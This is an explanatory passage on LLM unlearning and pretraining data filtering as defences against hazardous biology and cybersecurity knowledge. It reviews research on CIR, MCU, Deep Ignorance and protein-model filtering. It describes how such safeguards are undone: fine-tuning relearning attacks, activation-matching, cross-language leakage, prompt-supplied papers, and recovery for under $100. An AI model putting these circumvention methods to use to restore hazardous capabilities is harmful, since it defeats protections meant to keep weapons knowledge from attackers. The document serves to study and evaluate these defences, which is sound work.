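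Methods that make a model resist fine-tuning are a more direct problem for the test, because it works by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger ran the test on RepNoise, a 2024 method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. They used a model supplied by the inventors of RepNoise. After searching more widely than usual for training settings that worked, they reached accuracy as good as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They did not test Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model to withstand attempts to fine-tune it, because the paper that introduced TAR had already shown that it fails against a common form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Roger expected that TAR's inventors could adapt it to that attack as well, but he did not find it reassuring that protection against one kind of fine-tuning failed to carry over to another. He and Deeb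 also tried and failed to reproduce another method that was supposed to be somewhat robust to fine-tuning.

A tester who uses too few settings could therefore conclude that knowledge is gone when it is only hard to recover. Knowledge locked behind a password, which Roger had warned the test would miss, is the extreme case. If a technique could hide knowledge that well, he would also distrust a model unlearned with the same technique and no password, even if nobody could extract anything from it. How convincing a pass is depends on the attacks the tester tried. The high recovery rates of 2024 don't have this weakness, because those attacks succeeded.

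### Looking inside unlearned models

Meng (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, calls relearning an established robustness test for unlearning. Evidence that doesn't depend on retraining is also useful, because it can't be an effect of the retraining itself. Anthropic published such evidence in November 2026, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap examined individual neurons in public models that other researchers had put through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. Neurons are small units inside a model that respond to particular patterns and influence its output. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge.

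In the usual exam, a model picks A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some models that did badly on the exam could therefore still identify the right answer.

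The report describes two ways in which the methods hide knowledge. Some methods, including those that look most successful on the ordinary exam, leave a model that works normally until it processes text about cybersecurity, which disturbs its internal calculations. Others, including gradient ascent and TAR, let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output.

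For that reason, the count of 14 probably understates how often knowledge is hidden. Under two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, models ranked the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time, so they seem to fall outside the 14. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled the disturbance, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. A model can evidently fail both the exam and the probability check and still have the knowledge.

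Roger wrote that the unlearning methods of 2024 were much closer to refusal training than to removal. That comparison describes the methods' results better than how they work. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal study of public models unlearned on WMDP's biology questions, looked inside each model for a signal that makes it refuse, and found a clean signal in only one. A developer who checks only whether an unlearned model has learned to refuse would therefore miss most of the ways knowledge can stay hidden in it.

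## Can knowledge be removed or kept out, and does it stay out?

Despite the failures of 2024, Roger named three approaches to removal that looked promising to him in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, though he had doubts about all of them. A developer could teach the model false facts until it can't tell them from true ones, find a way to reverse the memorization of a document, or filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the facts.

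### Teaching false facts

Roger wanted to train models on plausible documents that contradict each other about dangerous topics, so that the models couldn't tell which claims were right. For example, a model that has read five different founding years for the World Health Organization, and can't tell which is right, is almost as ignorant of the year as a model that has read none of them. Roger warned that the method would take work to get right. The simplest version, training on wrong answers, had already failed the retraining test on knowledge from pretraining.

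He also had ethical concerns. Users with innocent questions might get the invented answers. People could catalogue the falsehoods, or question the model many times and check its answers against another source. He worried too that an AI company that plants lies in its own AIs may find it harder to make them credible promises, such as one of payment.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried a more elaborate version. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a large collection of biology texts in two ways, once with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and once with radical changes, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The resulting models seemed slightly slower to learn the dangerous material when later fine-tuned on it. But the false texts didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.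 O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test. They also think that errors invented separately for each document don't form a coherent false belief. Anthropic had earlier made the idea work in a proof of concept, so the difficulty may be doing it at scale.

### Editing a trained model

Roger had no specific proposal for reversing memorization, but he thought good interpretability research should eventually make it possible. The closest attempts so far start from an explanation of why ordinary unlearning is so easy to undo.

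Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" to illustrate how an unlearned fact can return. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact or by damaging the model's general concept of a capital. They compared the weight changes for different sentences and found that unlearning this one also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Later fine-tuning on other capitals would repair the shared concept and so restore the fact about Paris.

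In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that fine-tuning could reverse only the forgetting that happened after general performance had dropped, even by as little as 0.1%. This could explain the high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger found in 2024, since they allowed unlearning to damage a model's other abilities by up to 5%.

Their method, CIR, tries to stay below that threshold. The weight change for a layer is the product of two lists of numbers, the activations that enter the layer and the gradients that come back to it during training (which indicate how its output should change). CIR cleans both lists before multiplying them:

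1. It records the activations and gradients while the model processes the forget set.
2. It finds their average and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. These directions are common to many texts, so they probably don't belong to any single fact.
3. It subtracts the part of each activation and gradient that lies along those directions.
4. It computes the weight change from what is left.

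For activations, step 3 looks like this:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

Here *a*′ is the activation without its average direction, and the *pᵢ* are the principal components. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They applied the method only to the MLPs, the parts of the model thought to store facts, and trained them to produce outputs on the forget set that don't resemble the original ones. They call this training goal MLP breaking.

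They stopped CIR once general performance had worsened by 0.1%, but allowed 3% for its strongest competitor, Circuit Breakers, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. After retraining, CIR had still lowered accuracy on hazardous biology 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers had. The multiple is that large mostly because Circuit Breakers achieved so little. Accuracy started at about 64%, so even if CIR had cut it to zero, Circuit Breakers would have lowered it by less than one percentage point.

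### Minor Component Unlearning

In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, built on CIR. They measured how far unlearning moves a model's activations along each principal component, and how much of that movement retraining undoes. Most of the movement was along a few dominant components, and retraining often undid more than 90% of it. A simplified mathematical model of training gives the same pattern:

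$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

The variance σ<sub>k</sub>² measures how much the activations vary along component *k*, *T<sub>r</sub>* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. Retraining undoes nearly all of the unlearning in a few steps where the variance is large, but takes far longer where it is small.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore takes the dominant components out of the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the directions that recover slowly. CIR filters the weight changes, while MCU alters what the training aims at, so a developer can use both. Xiao and colleagues tested the combination on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining on the others, with MLP breaking as the training goal in the last two columns:

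| Dataset | Original model | RMU, retrained | CIR, retrained | CIR and MCU, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 57.6% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| WMDP-Bio | 64.0% | 49.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 64.3% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

On WMDP-Cyber, the RMU model recovered 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing, or (54.6 − 25)/(57.6 − 25). With CIR and MCU, the recovery was 20%, or (31.6 − 25)/(57.6 − 25). The same calculation gives 64% for RMU and 4% for CIR and MCU on WMDP-Bio, and 91% and 14% on Years. These percentages aren't quite comparable with Deeb and Roger's recovery rates, because the original model's accuracy here was measured before any retraining.

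CIR and MCU also did much less damage to the model's general ability than RMU. On WMDP-Cyber, they lowered the general exam score from 65.1% to 64.7%, while RMU lowered it to 52.8%. Xiao and colleagues also combined CIR with an older technique for making training results more stable. This combination beat MCU on WMDP-Cyber, where accuracy after retraining was only 28.5%, but did worse than MCU on the other two datasets.

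### What the low scores mean

The retraining attack was long, with 100 passes through the training facts for the two WMDP datasets and 30 for Years, and Xiao and colleagues reported its highest smoothed accuracy. But the WMDP datasets had only 203 questions on cybersecurity and 144 on biology, so the one-fifth held out for scoring came to about 41 and 29 questions.

Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from better guessing. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised CIR's accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. In one question, the right answer is that a testing tool's "-max_len" flag sets a maximum length, which a model could guess from the flag's name without remembering anything about the tool. The 20% for WMDP-Cyber could therefore overstate how much knowledge survived.

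Roger's password example illustrates a more serious problem, which applies to MCU because Xiao and colleagues designed it to withstand the kind of attack that the test uses. Their formula describes how slowly retraining reverses a change, not whether the weights still contain the fact. They also argue that the training signal along minor components averages out across examples, so even unlimited retraining on related facts could not reliably restore those components. If they are right, a low score for MCU is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

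Xiao and colleagues also tried a second attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. This restored almost all the knowledge that gradient ascent had removed, but the model unlearned with CIR and MCU together stayed at 28.7% on WMDP-Cyber and 28.0% on WMDP-Bio. They call this attack a strictly stronger threat, but on WMDP-Cyber it recovered less from their method than ordinary retraining did, so its results aren't an upper limit on what an attacker could recover. They did not test jailbreaks, or quantization (storing the weights with less precision), which can also bring unlearned knowledge back.

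Other languages would also be a good place to look for surviving knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that unlearning the English sentence about Paris carried over 54% to German, but only 16% to Russian and 4% to Portuguese. They measured ordinary unlearning, not CIR. Still, a fact that seems gone in English might survive in Portuguese, and a retraining test done only in English would miss it.

The results are the best evidence so far that editing can remove knowledge learned in pretraining. CIR targets what is specific to each fact, which gives some reason to expect that it really removes the knowledge. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence against the 2024 methods, where a successful attack showed conclusively that the knowledge was still there. The results also cover only a few hundred facts. Sondej and Yang expect that full protection in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning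 orders of magnitude more, using training material that experts would have to write and keep secret.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) unlearn first and then train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model never receives the old weights, so it should not acquire knowledge that unlearning suppressed in the old model's outputs but left in its weights.

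O'Brien and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept. The models had at most 500 million parameters (weights), and the fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 500 steps. Distillation also requires training another model, and avoiding that was part of the attraction of unlearning.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the training data avoids the question of whether knowledge is hidden or gone, provided that the filter catches everything, but Roger doubted that it would. A large model might guess the forbidden facts from permitted ones, and a filter strict enough to prevent this might damage useful related knowledge. He also thought that experiments on small models would only partly show how a filter would work on a large one, so a developer would have to get the filter right on the first attempt at an expensive training run.

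For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter first checked every document for terms typical of hazardous biology. In the full version, documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a small model trained to tell dangerous biology from harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text.

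The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer to a hazardous biology question separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge.

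Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because it could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology without training two models.

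These models were small, and the unfiltered one reached only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so the experiment couldn't show how much a frontier model would guess. Anthropic's experience suggests that a real filter can leave a model with much of the harmful knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing.

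### The $80 recovery in protein models

On 26 October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a less encouraging result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in missing ones, much as a language model predicts missing words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein.

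Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins, and even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after $47 to $79 of computing.

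Unlike the retraining test, this fine-tuning used the material that the filter had removed, so it could teach the models what they had missed. Its result therefore doesn't show that filtering had left viral knowledge hidden in the weights. In a separate comparison, filters that removed only some families of viruses hurt performance mainly on those families, so knowledge of one family evidently contributed little to knowledge of another.

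In one apparent exception, fine-tuning the filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap on viral mutations between it and an unfiltered model that had received no such fine-tuning. When Maiwald and colleagues gave both models the same training, a gap of 0.091 in correlation remained, down from about 0.116. The training had mostly made both models better at predicting the effects of mutations in general.

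Scale, an AI company that worked on *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models, where common techniques can recover it. Its example is Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. Although a filtered model can't remember sequences it never saw, it can learn related patterns from the remaining data. This is close to Roger's worry about guessing, for which Maiwald and colleagues found some support. As their models grew, the filtered ones improved at predicting viral mutations about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones.

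The protein result is less of a contrast with *Deep Ignorance* than it seems. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100, because a full 10,000-step attack takes only about ten hours on one modern graphics processor. O'Brien and colleagues present the same 10,000 steps as a measure of resistance. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a defence can be ten times stronger than its rivals and still be cheap to break.

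The price doesn't include the work of finding the data or the skill needed to use it. Language models may be better protected here than biological models, because viral protein sequences are mostly public and neatly labelled, whereas an attacker who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to find and select suitable text. Technical skill is becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can help people strip the safeguards from biological models, and that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

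Filtering may also hold up better in larger models. In the protein study, the resources needed to recover the filtered knowledge rose steeply with the number of parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But someone with a filtered language model may not need to retrain it, because a language model can read a virology paper in its prompt, while the protein models accept only a sequence.
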